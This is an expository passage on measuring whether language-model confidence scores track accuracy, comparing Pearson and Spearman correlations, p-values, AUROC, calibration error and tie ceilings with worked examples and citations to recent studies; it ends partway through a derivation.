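# Testing whether model confidence tracks accuracy on small question sets: Pearson, Spearman and statistical significance

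## What is being correlated when confidence is checked against accuracy?

A large language model's wrong answers can read as fluently as its right ones, so users would like each answer to come with a score that is high when the answer is probably right and low when it probably isn't. Any method that produces such a score is a confidence estimator. To test an estimator, researchers run the model on questions with known answers and check whether the scores are higher where the model does better. Very often they summarize the result with a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, and report a p-value with it.

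Two papers that report "the correlation between confidence and accuracy" may be reporting quite different quantities. They can differ in where the confidence comes from, what counts as accuracy, and what each data point represents.

### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model to rate its confidence in its answer, say from 0 to 100. The number or phrase it writes is its stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence.

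At every step, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and an estimator can multiply or average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the product over the whole answer as the basic form.

To measure agreement, the researcher puts the same question to the model many times and counts how often the same answer comes back. This requires only the answers, so it also works with commercial models whose providers don't release token probabilities, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) points out. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 estimators, of which ten use token probabilities, thirteen use agreement and four use the model's stated confidence. Some estimators combine these methods. For example, one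 in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averages all ten digits the model could have written as its confidence, weighting each by its token probability.

Some papers report uncertainty instead, which is high where confidence is low. A good uncertainty score therefore correlates negatively with accuracy unless the researchers reverse its sign first. Liu and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty, which depends on the question and the whole spread of possible answers, from confidence, which applies to one particular answer.

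In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2024) show how much the choice of estimator matters by trying several on the same questions: 187 on causal judgement, 250 on formal fallacies and 46 statistical puzzles. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large 2. They asked each model for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Separately, they told the model to think again and treated keeping the answer as a sign of confidence. For the two OpenAI models, they also recorded the probability of the deciding token, such as "yes" or "valid".

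On the formal fallacies, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo gave every answer a confidence score of 100, though roughly a third of the answers were wrong. Correlation is undefined when one variable is constant, so no coefficient could be computed. Token probability rose with accuracy but was well above it almost everywhere. Persistence depended heavily on the wording of the request, so a study tests an estimator together with its prompt. On the causal questions, Mistral kept 13% of its answers after a bare request to think again, but 98% when the request presented double-checking as routine and came after the question about confidence.

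### Two meanings of accuracy

Suppose a model answers five questions and states a confidence for each. Afterwards it attempts every question ten times. The figures here are invented.

| Question | Stated confidence | First answer right? (correctness label) | Right answers in ten attempts | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| B | 70 | 1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| C | 55 | 0 | 7 | 0.7 |
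| D | 45 | 1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| E | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Each row is one data point. The correctness label is 0 or 1 and describes a single answer. Sampled accuracy describes this model's chances of answering the question correctly, so it can fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The two measures differ on question C, which the model got wrong the first time but gets right in seven attempts out of ten.

Researchers can use correctness labels to test whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, or sampled accuracy to test whether it follows the model's chance of success from question to question. Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients are better suited to sampled accuracy. Pearson's measures how nearly the points lie on a straight line, while Spearman's measures only how well the two rankings match. In the table, confidence and sampled accuracy have a Pearson coefficient of 0.94 and a Spearman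 coefficient of 0.90. Pearson's coefficient can also be computed with the 0/1 labels, but here it is 0.65 for the same model and the same stated confidences.

Both kinds of accuracy are in current use. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. They used the probability the model gave to the correct option as its accuracy on each question, so they did not need to sample answers. They chose Pearson's coefficient because their data were continuous and they wanted to know how linear the relationship was. The average correlation was 0.04 for confidence stated before training and 0.73 for the trained estimator.

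Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used both meanings. Ding measured confidence as agreement over 50 attempts and compared it with sampled accuracy and with whether the majority answer was correct. The second comparison was included because a system that votes over many attempts gives users only the majority answer. For the small model gpt-4.1-nano on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, Spearman's coefficient was 0.12 with sampled accuracy and 0.21 with the correctness of the majority answer.

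A study may correlate a model's confidence with other models' accuracy rather than its own. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) correlated a model's confidence signals with the share of other models that failed each question. Averaged over models, the Spearman coefficient on one set of contest mathematics was 0.557 for a measure of how much the answers changed under rewording, and 0.262 for the average entropy of the token probabilities (how widely they spread over possible next tokens). These results concern how hard a question is for models in general, so an estimator could do well on them and still miss the errors peculiar to its own model.

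### P-values, confidence intervals and AUROC

On a small set of questions, confidence and accuracy can correlate by chance. The null hypothesis is that the two are unrelated in the long run. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting a coefficient at least as far from zero as the one observed.

For the five questions above, we can find the p-value by counting. The five sampled accuracies can be paired with the five confidences in 120 ways, all equally likely under the null hypothesis. Five of these pairings give a Spearman coefficient of 0.90 or higher and another five give −0.90 or lower, so p is 10/120, or about 0.08. This is above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so a correlation of 0.90 on five questions is not statistically significant.

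A p-value reflects both the strength of the association and the amount of data, so it does not measure how good the estimator is. It is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Pawitan and Holmes split answers to the causal questions by whether the stated confidence was at least 95. GPT-4o was right on 80% of its high-confidence answers and 60% of the others (p = 0.0083). Mistral's gap was not much smaller, at 71% against 56%, but only about one in seven of its answers were low-confidence, and p was 0.18.

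*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) correlated stated confidence with correctness labels for six frontier models. For Claude Fable 5 the coefficient was 0.12 (p = 0.032), which is statistically significant but far too weak to help anyone decide which answers to trust. DeepSeek V4's coefficient was indistinguishable from zero, and its confidence varied little, with a mean of 88.0 and a standard deviation of 5.2 points.

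A confidence interval, which is unrelated to the model's confidence, gives a range for the coefficient rather than a yes-or-no result. If a study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true value. For gpt-4.1-nano, Ding's interval for sampled accuracy ran from −0.04 to 0.29. It includes zero, so the data are compatible with no association. The interval for the majority label ran from 0.07 to 0.34, which excludes zero. But the two intervals overlap over most of their length, so it would be rash to conclude that agreement predicts the label better.

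When answers are labeled right or wrong, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a more direct measure than a correlation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 when confidence is uninformative and 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The table has three right first answers (A, B and D) and two wrong ones (C and E), which makes six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in every pair except D and C, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

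### What one data point stands for

In statistics, the unit of analysis is what each row in such a table represents. It doesn't have to be a question, and the choice often determines which measure makes sense.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, had five models write biographies and short factual texts in response to 900 prompts. They cut each text into sentences and, separately, into single claims. A language model then marked every piece against the matching Wikipedia article. The change of unit alone moved the accuracy a long way: in the biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were right but only 46% of the sentences, since a sentence usually contains several claims. (The claim figure also leaves out subjective claims, which nobody can check.)

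For claims and sentences, which have 0/1 labels, Bouchard and colleagues reported AUROC and other measures. The best estimator for each model and dataset had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80 on claims. For whole responses, they averaged the labels into a share of correct claims, which can take many values, and used Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients instead. The ranking of the estimators also changed. On the factual texts about science and geography, estimators based on graphs of which responses support which claims matched the best on single claims but were rarely competitive on whole responses. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that noise in the claim scores may compound when the scores are averaged.

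The unit can also be a group of answers or a dataset. *Confidence-Aware Automated Assessment of Student-Drawn Scientific Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.649 (p < 0.01) between mean confidence and accuracy across proficiency labels, so each point represents many drawings.

The unit of analysis can also be a whole model. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, gave twelve models 1,965 medical questions and found a correlation of −0.40 (p = .001) between accuracy and mean confidence on correct answers. Less accurate models tended to be more confident, but this does not mean that any single model is more confident when it is wrong. GPT-4o's confidence, for example, averaged 64.4 when it was right and 59.0 when it was wrong.

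It is unclear how many data points that study used. The abstract describes one mean confidence and one accuracy per model, which would make twelve points, and the twelve rows of the published table give a coefficient of about −0.43 with a p-value of about 0.17. The methods section, however, describes correlating "across models and medical fields". Twelve models in five specialties would make sixty points, enough to bring the p-value down to roughly the reported figure. Those sixty points would not be independent observations, because each model contributes five of them.

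### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its numerical level. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual frequency of being right. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are correct.

If the model adds 20 points to every confidence in the five-question example, it states 100, 90, 75, 65 and 40. Both correlation coefficients and AUROC stay the same, because neither the order of the questions nor the spacing between them has changed. But the average confidence, which was 54 and matched the average sampled accuracy of 54%, is now 74. Correlation cannot detect this 20-point overconfidence. Conversely, a model that stated 54 for all five questions would match its overall accuracy, but its confidences would not help anyone choose which answers to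 check. Discrimination is enough for deciding which answers to send to a human reviewer, but treating "80" as a probability requires calibration as well.

The standard summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) computed it on 2,000 medical questions per model in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*. They sorted the answers into bins by stated confidence, took the gap in each bin between mean confidence and the share of right answers, and averaged the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest error of the six models, 0.060, but ranked third in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy and fifth in calibration.

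### Why the question sets are small

Several of these studies used hundreds or thousands of questions. Tests of reasoning models often use far fewer because they rely on mathematics contests. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 15 questions, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer, so marking is easy. Two of these contests are held each year, and the usual benchmark combines them into a set of 30 questions. *Think Just Enough* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) tested token entropy as a confidence signal on the 2024 and 2025 AIME sets, with 30 questions each, and on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond.

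Researchers could pool many years of old contests, but a model's training data may include the old problems. Using a recent contest reduces that risk, and *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, notes this in explaining its choice of benchmarks. One of those benchmarks, from the February 2026 HMMT contest, has 33 problems because its compilers dropped those that require a proof or a construction. Selecting for difficulty shrinks a set further. The Apex benchmark, which the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) uses, consists of 12 problems from 2025 contests that the leading models of the time could not solve.

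With 30 problems, one more right answer raises the score by about three percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that scores on small contest sets had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points when only the random seed changed. Developers respond by repeating the test, and the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) averages 50 runs on AIME 2025. Repetition helps only in part. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), an untuned base model scored 8.4% on AIME 2026 with an interval of about 8 points either way, despite 32 attempts at every problem. More attempts make the accuracy estimate for each problem more precise, but a correlation across problems still has only 30 data points.

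## What do Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients measure, and when do they disagree?

Both coefficients are calculated from the same pairs, one confidence and one accuracy per question. Pearson's coefficient, usually written r, uses the values themselves, while Spearman's uses only their ranks. The two are often close, but with ten questions, a single unusual one can make them differ widely, as in these two invented sets.

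| Question | Set A: confidence | Set A: accuracy | Set B: confidence | Set B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
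| 10 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

In set A, confidence ranks all ten questions in order of accuracy. In set B, confidence is unrelated to accuracy for the first nine questions and very low for the tenth, which the model always gets wrong. Pearson's coefficient is 0.87 for both sets. Spearman's is 1 for set A and 0.27 for set B.

### Pearson's coefficient

Computing r starts with two differences for each question, its confidence minus the average confidence and its accuracy minus the average accuracy. The product of these differences is positive if the question is above average on both or below average on both, and negative if it is above on one and below on the other. The average of these products is the covariance.

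Covariance depends on the units: writing confidence as 80 instead of 0.80 makes it a hundred times larger. Dividing by the standard deviations of both variables removes the units and keeps the result between −1 and 1. The number of questions cancels out in the division, so the formula needs only sums:

$$r=\frac{S_{xy}}{\sqrt{S_{xx}\,S_{yy}}}$$

Here S<sub>xy</sub> is the sum of the products, S<sub>xx</sub> is the sum of the squared differences for confidence, and S<sub>yy</sub> is the same sum for accuracy.

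In set A the products add up to 0.1275. The squared differences add up to 0.02625 for confidence and 0.825 for accuracy, so r = 0.1275 / √(0.02625 × 0.825), or 0.87. Question 10 contributes 0.135 × 0.45, about 0.061, which is nearly half of the numerator.

Pearson's coefficient reaches 1 only if all the points lie on one rising straight line. The points in Set A would lie on such a line if the last confidence were 0.89. Raising it to 0.99 lowers r to 0.87, even though the higher confidence is justified because the model always answers that question correctly.

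Multiplying every confidence by a positive constant leaves r unchanged, just as adding 20 points to each did in the earlier five-question example. So r stays the same even when confidences are compressed into a narrow range. If a model's confidence rises linearly from 0.80 to 0.89 as its accuracy rises from 0.1 to 1.0, r is 1.

### Spearman's coefficient

For Spearman's coefficient, rank the questions from lowest to highest confidence, rank them again by accuracy, and compute Pearson's r on the two sets of ranks. (Tied questions share a mid-rank, the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy.) If there are no ties, the calculation reduces to a shorter formula, which *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of confidence in machine translation, prints:

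$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of questions and d is the difference between a question's two ranks. In set A every d is zero, so the coefficient is 1. In set B the squared differences add up to 120, so the coefficient is 1 − 720/990, or about 0.27.

Ranks keep the order of the questions but not the distances between them, so any transformation that preserves that order, even a nonlinear one, leaves Spearman's coefficient unchanged.

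This matters because many confidence scores have no natural scale. A researcher can report a token probability p directly, as log p, or as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). All three put the questions in the same order, so Spearman's coefficient for set A is 1 on every scale. But converting set A's probabilities to log-odds stretches the gap between 0.88 and 0.99, and r drops from 0.87 to 0.69. Two teams could therefore run the same estimator on the same questions and publish different values of r.

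Bao and colleagues use Spearman's coefficient to compare signals of difficulty as different as token entropy and solution length. On HARP, a set of contest mathematics problems, the strongest signal was the length of the model's solutions to altered versions of a problem, with a coefficient of 0.623. Taking the logarithm of the lengths would not have changed that figure.

The drawback is that Spearman's coefficient treats all steps between neighbouring ranks alike. If the estimator swaps two neighbouring questions, this lowers the coefficient by the same amount whether their accuracies are 0.50 and 0.51 or 0.10 and 0.90.

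### When one question produces the correlation

Without question 10, both coefficients for set B are exactly zero. With it, Pearson's is 0.87 (p ≈ 0.001 by the usual formula), which suggests an excellent estimator, but Spearman's is only 0.27 (p ≈ 0.45), which is no good evidence of any association.

Pearson's coefficient is high because question 10 is far from the rest. If its confidence had been 0.70 and its accuracy 0.50, it would still rank last on both. Spearman's coefficient would therefore stay at 0.27, but Pearson's would fall to 0.46.

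Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, run the same demonstration with 19 uncorrelated points and a twentieth, and Pearson's coefficient rises as they move the twentieth further from the rest. They advise reviewers to pay particular attention to any correlation published without a scatter plot. They also warn against deleting extreme points too readily, because an outlier may be a genuine observation.

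The low confidence on question 10 could well be a genuine signal. The model fails that question every time, and the estimator gave it a confidence of 0.10, which is the warning a user would want. But the estimator doesn't sort the other nine questions at all, so the correlation of 0.87 isn't evidence that it sorts questions well in general. Whether it reliably flags questions the model always fails is worth investigating, but set B contains only one of them.

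Spearman's coefficient limits the influence of an outlier but doesn't remove it. Question 10 still raises the coefficient from zero to 0.27. Spearman's coefficient is also less robust to several outliers than to one. *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* adds outliers to 100 uncorrelated observations. The distance of a single outlier doesn't affect Spearman's coefficient. As the number of outliers grows, both coefficients rise, and with 100 outliers the gap between them is much smaller.

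Pernet, Wilcox and Rousselet (2012), in *Robust Correlation Analyses*, simulated normally distributed data in which 10% of the points were outliers, varying the true correlation and the sample size. Pearson's coefficient estimated the true correlation properly in 5% of these cases and Spearman's in 49%. "Skipped" correlations, which detect outliers and leave them out, did so in every case. But the simulated outliers were deliberate contamination. In set B, a skipped correlation would drop question 10 and return zero, hiding the one useful thing the estimator did.

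### Which coefficient is more stable?

A study usually has only one set of questions, so it matters how much each coefficient would vary across similar sets. De Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016) measured this by simulation in *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*. They drew 100,000 samples at each of 25 sample sizes between 5 and 1,000, and computed both coefficients on each one.

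When both variables were normally distributed, Pearson's coefficient varied less from sample to sample than Spearman's. The standard deviation of Spearman's coefficient was 0.7% larger than that of Pearson's when the true Pearson correlation was 0.2, 3–4% larger at 0.4, and as much as 18% larger at 0.8.

Both coefficients were also slightly too low on average in small samples, especially Spearman's. When the true Pearson correlation is 0.8, the true Spearman correlation is 0.786. In samples of five, Pearson's averaged 0.754 and Spearman's averaged 0.688. In samples of twenty, they averaged 0.792 and 0.758.

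The advantage shifted to Spearman's coefficient when the variables had heavy tails, meaning that extreme values were more common than in a normal distribution. With a true Pearson correlation of 0.4, the standard deviation of Pearson's coefficient exceeded that of Spearman's by 13.5% in samples of 18, by 26% in samples of 213 and by 27.3% in samples of 1,000.

De Winter and colleagues tested the effect of an outlier by adding one point to 200 normally distributed observations, trying every position up to five standard deviations from the mean on either variable. Pearson's coefficient was 0.231 without the extra point and ranged from 0.100 to 0.312 with it. Spearman's was 0.222 without it and ranged from 0.204 to 0.233 with it. The extra point was only one of 201 observations, and each question in a set of ten has far more influence.

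They then drew samples from large real datasets. One was a survey of 9,077 learner and new drivers about their driving errors and violations. Most drivers answered "never" to most questions, so the answers had heavy tails. In samples of 200, Spearman's coefficient came closer to the Pearson correlation of the full dataset than the sample's own Pearson coefficient did. On a set of ability tests, whose scores had light tails, Pearson's was slightly better.

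Neither coefficient was accurate in small samples. For samples of 25 drivers, Pearson's coefficient missed its true value by 0.19 on average and Spearman's missed its own by 0.17. The true correlations between the survey questions averaged only about 0.17, so the typical error was as large as the quantity being estimated. The choice of coefficient matters less than the number of observations. In these datasets, choosing Spearman's reduced the standard deviation by about 20% at best. Doubling the sample reduces it by about 29%, since it shrinks with the square root of the sample size. (The paper gives 41%, which is how much the standard deviation grows when the sample is halved.)

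De Winter and colleagues recommend Pearson's coefficient when tails are light and outliers unlikely, and Spearman's otherwise. Spearman's is therefore often the better fit for stated confidence, because models tend to give nearly everything a high score, with an occasional low one. In an unrelated field, *Evaluation of critical data processing steps for reliable prediction of gene co-expression* found that Spearman's gave better results on average with fewer than 30 samples, while Pearson's was generally better from about 30 to 100. The paper attributes this to extreme values weighing more heavily in small datasets. That explanation is plausible for question sets too, though 30 is not a universal threshold.

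### Curved relationships

*Myths About Linear and Monotonic Associations* (van den Heuvel and Zhan, 2022) argues that textbooks are wrong to recommend, as they often do, Pearson's coefficient for straight-line relationships and Spearman's for curved monotonic ones (those that never change direction). The paper gives families of distributions with a curved monotonic relationship for which Pearson's coefficient is the better choice for testing whether two variables are related at all, and a family with a linear relationship for which the rank coefficients are better.

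Pearson's coefficient, r, equals 1 only for a straight line, but it can still help detect a curved relationship because it can be far from zero for a curve. Suppose a model's accuracies run from 0.1 to 1.0 in equal steps and its confidence is always the square of its accuracy. The points lie on a curve, but r is still 0.97.

How well a test detects an association depends on both the coefficient's typical size and how much it varies by chance. Yasenov's summary of the argument in *The Secret Life of Correlation* (2025) points to the distribution of the data and to whether the scatter around the trend is wider in some places than in others. A gentle bend in the plot therefore does not by itself rule out Pearson's coefficient. An isolated point, like question 10 in set B, is a much bigger problem for it.

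### Does the choice change published conclusions?

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tests whether language models can predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would give up a correct answer when a user pushes back. It covers nine evaluations and twelve model entries, some of them the same model with and without reasoning. The Capability evaluation, which is close to this report's topic, compares the model's predictions with its measured accuracy on different academic subjects, so each data point is a subject.

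Blandfort and Pawar used Pearson's coefficient as their main score, but they wanted to know whether predictions tracked which conditions had higher rates. That is largely a question about ranking, so they rescored everything with Spearman's. No method's average changed by more than 0.05. When a model was given only a description of the situation, the average correlation between its predictions and its behaviour rose from 0.04 to 0.06. When it was given the exact test questions, the average fell from 0.24 to 0.23. The largest change was for a method that predicts a model's behaviour using only the average behaviour of other models. Its average fell from 0.53 to 0.48 but remained well ahead.

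They conclude that the ordering of the methods is preserved, which is true of the large differences, but some methods with similar averages change places. One method is to show the model the exact questions from two conditions and ask which would have the higher rate. Its average rose from 0.22 to 0.25, which put it ahead of asking the model directly for a rate on the same questions.

The results for single evaluations were less stable. On Capability, the same comparison method scored 0.09 with Pearson's coefficient and 0.29 with Spearman's. On an evaluation of how often an agent hands a case over to a human, the average of other models' self-reports scored 0.17 with Pearson's and −0.05 with Spearman's.

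Each method's overall average covers as many as 93 combinations of model and evaluation, so when Pearson's coefficient is swapped for Spearman's, increases and decreases largely cancel. The small changes in the averages are good evidence that the paper's main conclusions don't depend on the choice of coefficient. But a study with one model and thirty questions has only one value of each coefficient, so researchers still have to check whether the two agree on their own data.

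### Reading a gap between the two

Spearman's coefficient is better suited to sorting questions, for instance to send the least certain tenth to a human reviewer. It is also safer when the confidence score has an arbitrary scale. Pearson's coefficient, r, is appropriate when a ten-point rise in confidence should go with a similar rise in accuracy across the whole scale. Even then, r shows only how nearly constant that rise is, not whether accuracy rises by ten points or one.

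Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) recommend computing both coefficients, which takes no extra data, in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a guide to having language models rate words for properties such as familiarity. They report that the two usually differ little, and that large gaps are most likely when a variable is skewed, with many low values and a few high ones. If Pearson's is higher, the correlation depends largely on items at the ends of the scale. If Spearman's is higher, the association lies mainly in the middle of the scale, and some items at the extremes deviate from it.

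Sets A and B fit this reading. In set B, Pearson's coefficient is higher because of question 10. In set A, Spearman's is higher because the last confidence is far above the others, although it is ranked correctly. But you can't tell from the two coefficients alone which question is responsible, or whether it reflects a typing error, a badly worded problem or a real success of the estimator. A scatter plot of ten or thirty points usually shows which question to look at.

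The plot is worth drawing even when the coefficients agree. Yax and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to predict its accuracy on medical questions and obtained a high r of 0.81, but their plot is U-shaped. Confidence was close to accuracy on questions the model usually got right, but far too high on many questions where it consistently chose the same wrong option. Confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options, although the model's actual accuracy was lower on many questions.

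Yax and colleagues plotted confidence against how strongly the model favoured one option, right or wrong, and found an almost linear relationship (r = 0.94). The estimator mostly tracked this preference on these questions, so it gave little warning of errors the model made consistently. On arithmetic questions, confidence instead correlated more strongly with accuracy (r = 0.99) than with the strength of the model's preference (r = 0.84). Yasenov notes that Spearman's coefficient, like Pearson's, is likely to miss a U-shaped relationship, so switching to ranks is not a reliable remedy.

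## What happens when many questions have the same accuracy?

The ten questions in sets A and B all had different accuracies. On a contest set, a strong model may solve all but a handful of the problems on every attempt, so those it always solves tie at 100%. Ties tend to become more common as systems improve. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) counted ties in expert quality scores for machine translation. For English to German, 53% of the pairs of translations of the same sentence had equal scores, and in three quarters of those ties the experts had found no error in either translation.

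When several questions have the same accuracy but different confidences, Spearman's coefficient cannot reach 1, however good the confidence estimator is. This limit is easy to calculate and is often surprisingly low.

### Mid-ranks and the ceiling

Suppose 24 of 30 questions have 100% accuracy and the other six each have a different lower accuracy. The six take ranks 1 to 6, and the 24 share a mid-rank of 18.5, halfway between 7 and 30.

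An estimator with untied confidences does best when it ranks the six weaker questions lowest, in the right order. Even then, the points don't lie on a straight line, because the other 24 questions have confidence ranks from 7 to 30 but all have an accuracy rank of 18.5.

To find the highest possible coefficient, start with the sum of squared differences from the average rank. For n untied ranks it is (n³ − n)/12. Giving t tied questions their average rank removes the spread within that group, which is (t³ − t)/12. Subtracting this for every group, and counting an untied question as a group of one, leaves S<sub>yy</sub> = (n³ − Σt³)/12 for accuracy. In the best ordering, the confidence ranks in each group average exactly to the group's mid-rank, which makes S<sub>xy</sub> equal to S<sub>yy</sub>. Pearson's formula, applied to the ranks, then reduces to the square root of S<sub>yy</sub>/S<sub>xx</sub>:

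$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{n^3-\sum t^3}{n^3-n}}\approx\sqrt{1-\sum s^3}$$

Here s is the share of questions at each accuracy value. In the example, Σt³ is 24³ + 6, or 13,830, so the ceiling is √(13,170/26,970), about 0.70. The sum of cubed shares is the probability that three questions drawn at random, with replacement, all have the same accuracy. Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2026), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, call this the double-tie probability.

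Because the formula cubes the number of questions in each tied group, one large group causes nearly all of the reduction in the maximum Spearman correlation. This table gives the maximum for 30 questions when those with accuracy below 100% all have different accuracies.

| Questions at 100% | Highest possible Spearman coefficient |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 |
| 15 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.84 |
| 24 | 0.70 |
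| 27 | 0.52 |
| 29 | 0.31 |

The number of possible accuracy values matters much less than how evenly the questions are spread over them. Ten attempts per question allow only eleven values, but if the questions are spread evenly, the maximum possible Spearman correlation is still above 0.99.

With 24 questions at 100% accuracy, Spearman's coefficient mostly measures whether confidence separates the questions the model always solves from the rest. If the estimator gives the six weaker questions the lowest confidence but ranks them in exactly the reverse order, the coefficient drops only from 0.70 to 0.68. If it orders five of them correctly but gives its highest confidence to the sixth, say the one with 90% accuracy, the coefficient drops from 0.70 to 0.51.

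Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* that a coefficient from data with many zeros means little without its attainable range. In one of their simulations, where most values of both variables were zero, the average coefficient was 0.35 and the highest possible was 0.40, so a coefficient that looked modest indicated a strong association. Other coefficients are negligible even relative to their maximum. Among 40,284 Spanish insurance customers, most of whom had made no claims, the coefficient between motor and home claims was 0.0031, and the maximum was 0.17.

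Their ceilings apply to a version of Spearman's coefficient that does not adjust the denominator for ties. In the 24-of-30 example, that version can reach at most 0.49, the square of 0.70. Dividing a coefficient by its ceiling is therefore valid only if both come from the same version. The division also magnifies the sampling error. At a ceiling of 0.70, an uncertainty of 0.19 in the coefficient becomes 0.27 in the ratio.

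### Right and wrong answers

When answers are labeled 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the right answers all tie with one another, as do the wrong answers. Each group therefore shares one mid-rank, the average of the ranks it occupies. Pearson's r doesn't depend on the scale, so we can replace the two mid-ranks with the labels. Spearman's coefficient is then the Pearson correlation between the confidence ranks and the labels.

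When each answer is scored as right or wrong, Spearman's correlation is a rescaled AUROC. Let A be the AUROC and p the share of right answers, and suppose no two confidences tie. Pearson's r between a 0/1 variable and any other variable equals the difference between the two group averages, times √(p(1 − p)), divided by the other variable's standard deviation. For Spearman's correlation, the other variable is the confidence rank, so the difference is the average rank of the right answers minus that of the wrong answers.

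That difference is zero when A is 0.5. Whenever a right answer moves up one place past a wrong one, the difference grows by n times as much as A does, so it must equal n(A − 0.5). The standard deviation of n untied ranks is about n/√12. Putting these together gives

$$\rho=\sqrt{3p(1-p)}\,(2A-1)$$

The exact coefficient is larger than the formula's result by a factor of n/√(n² − 1), which is 1.02 for five questions and almost exactly 1 for thirty. In the five-question table at the start of this report, three first answers were right and AUROC was 5/6. The formula gives 0.57, and the exact coefficient is 0.58.

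If confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, A is 1 and the coefficient is √(3p(1 − p)). This is the same ceiling as before, since 1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ equals 3p(1 − p). The ceiling is 0.87 at 50% accuracy and 0.52 at 90%.

An estimator with an AUROC of 0.80 on a model that gets half its answers right also has a Spearman coefficient of 0.52. So the same coefficient can come from a perfect ranking on an easy set or a mediocre one on a harder set. When a paper compares Spearman coefficients between confidence and correctness across several models, and concludes that confidence is less informative in the more accurate ones, the differences in the coefficients may reflect little more than the differences in accuracy.

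### One wrong answer in thirty

Suppose a model gets 29 of 30 questions right. The right answers have confidences evenly spaced from 0.90 to 0.99, and the wrong answer has a confidence of 0.10. AUROC is 1 and Pearson's coefficient is 0.99. Spearman's coefficient is 0.31, the highest it can be when one of 30 answers is wrong and no confidences are tied.

If the wrong answer's confidence rises to 0.89, it still ranks last, so AUROC and Spearman's coefficient stay the same, but Pearson's falls to 0.35.

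These numbers are all correct. Pearson's coefficient is high when the gap between right and wrong answers is large compared with the spread among the right ones, and a large gap is useful in practice. If the wrong answer is at 0.10, someone who wants to flag doubtful answers could set the threshold almost anywhere between 0.10 and 0.90. The threshold would have to be between 0.89 and 0.90 if the wrong answer were at 0.89, and it would probably fail on new questions.

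But all three measures depend heavily on the confidence given to a single answer. If one right answer had lower confidence than the wrong one, AUROC would be 0.97 and Spearman's coefficient 0.29. If the wrong answer had the highest confidence of all, AUROC would be 0 and Spearman's coefficient −0.31. Even an AUROC of 1 is not conclusive, because chance alone would give the wrong answer the lowest confidence one time in thirty.

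### Why the shortcut formula fails

The short formula for Spearman's coefficient, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), uses only the rank differences, d. The sum of their squares, Σd², equals S<sub>xx</sub> + S<sub>yy</sub> − 2S<sub>xy</sub>. Without ties, S<sub>xx</sub> and S<sub>yy</sub> both equal (n³ − n)/12, so Σd² is enough to determine the coefficient. Ties in accuracy reduce S<sub>yy</sub>, but the formula still uses (n³ − n)/12, so it counts the reduction as agreement between the rankings.

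If c is the ceiling and ρ the correct coefficient, and confidence has no ties, the result is

$$\text{shortcut}=\tfrac{1}{2}(1-c^2)+c\rho$$

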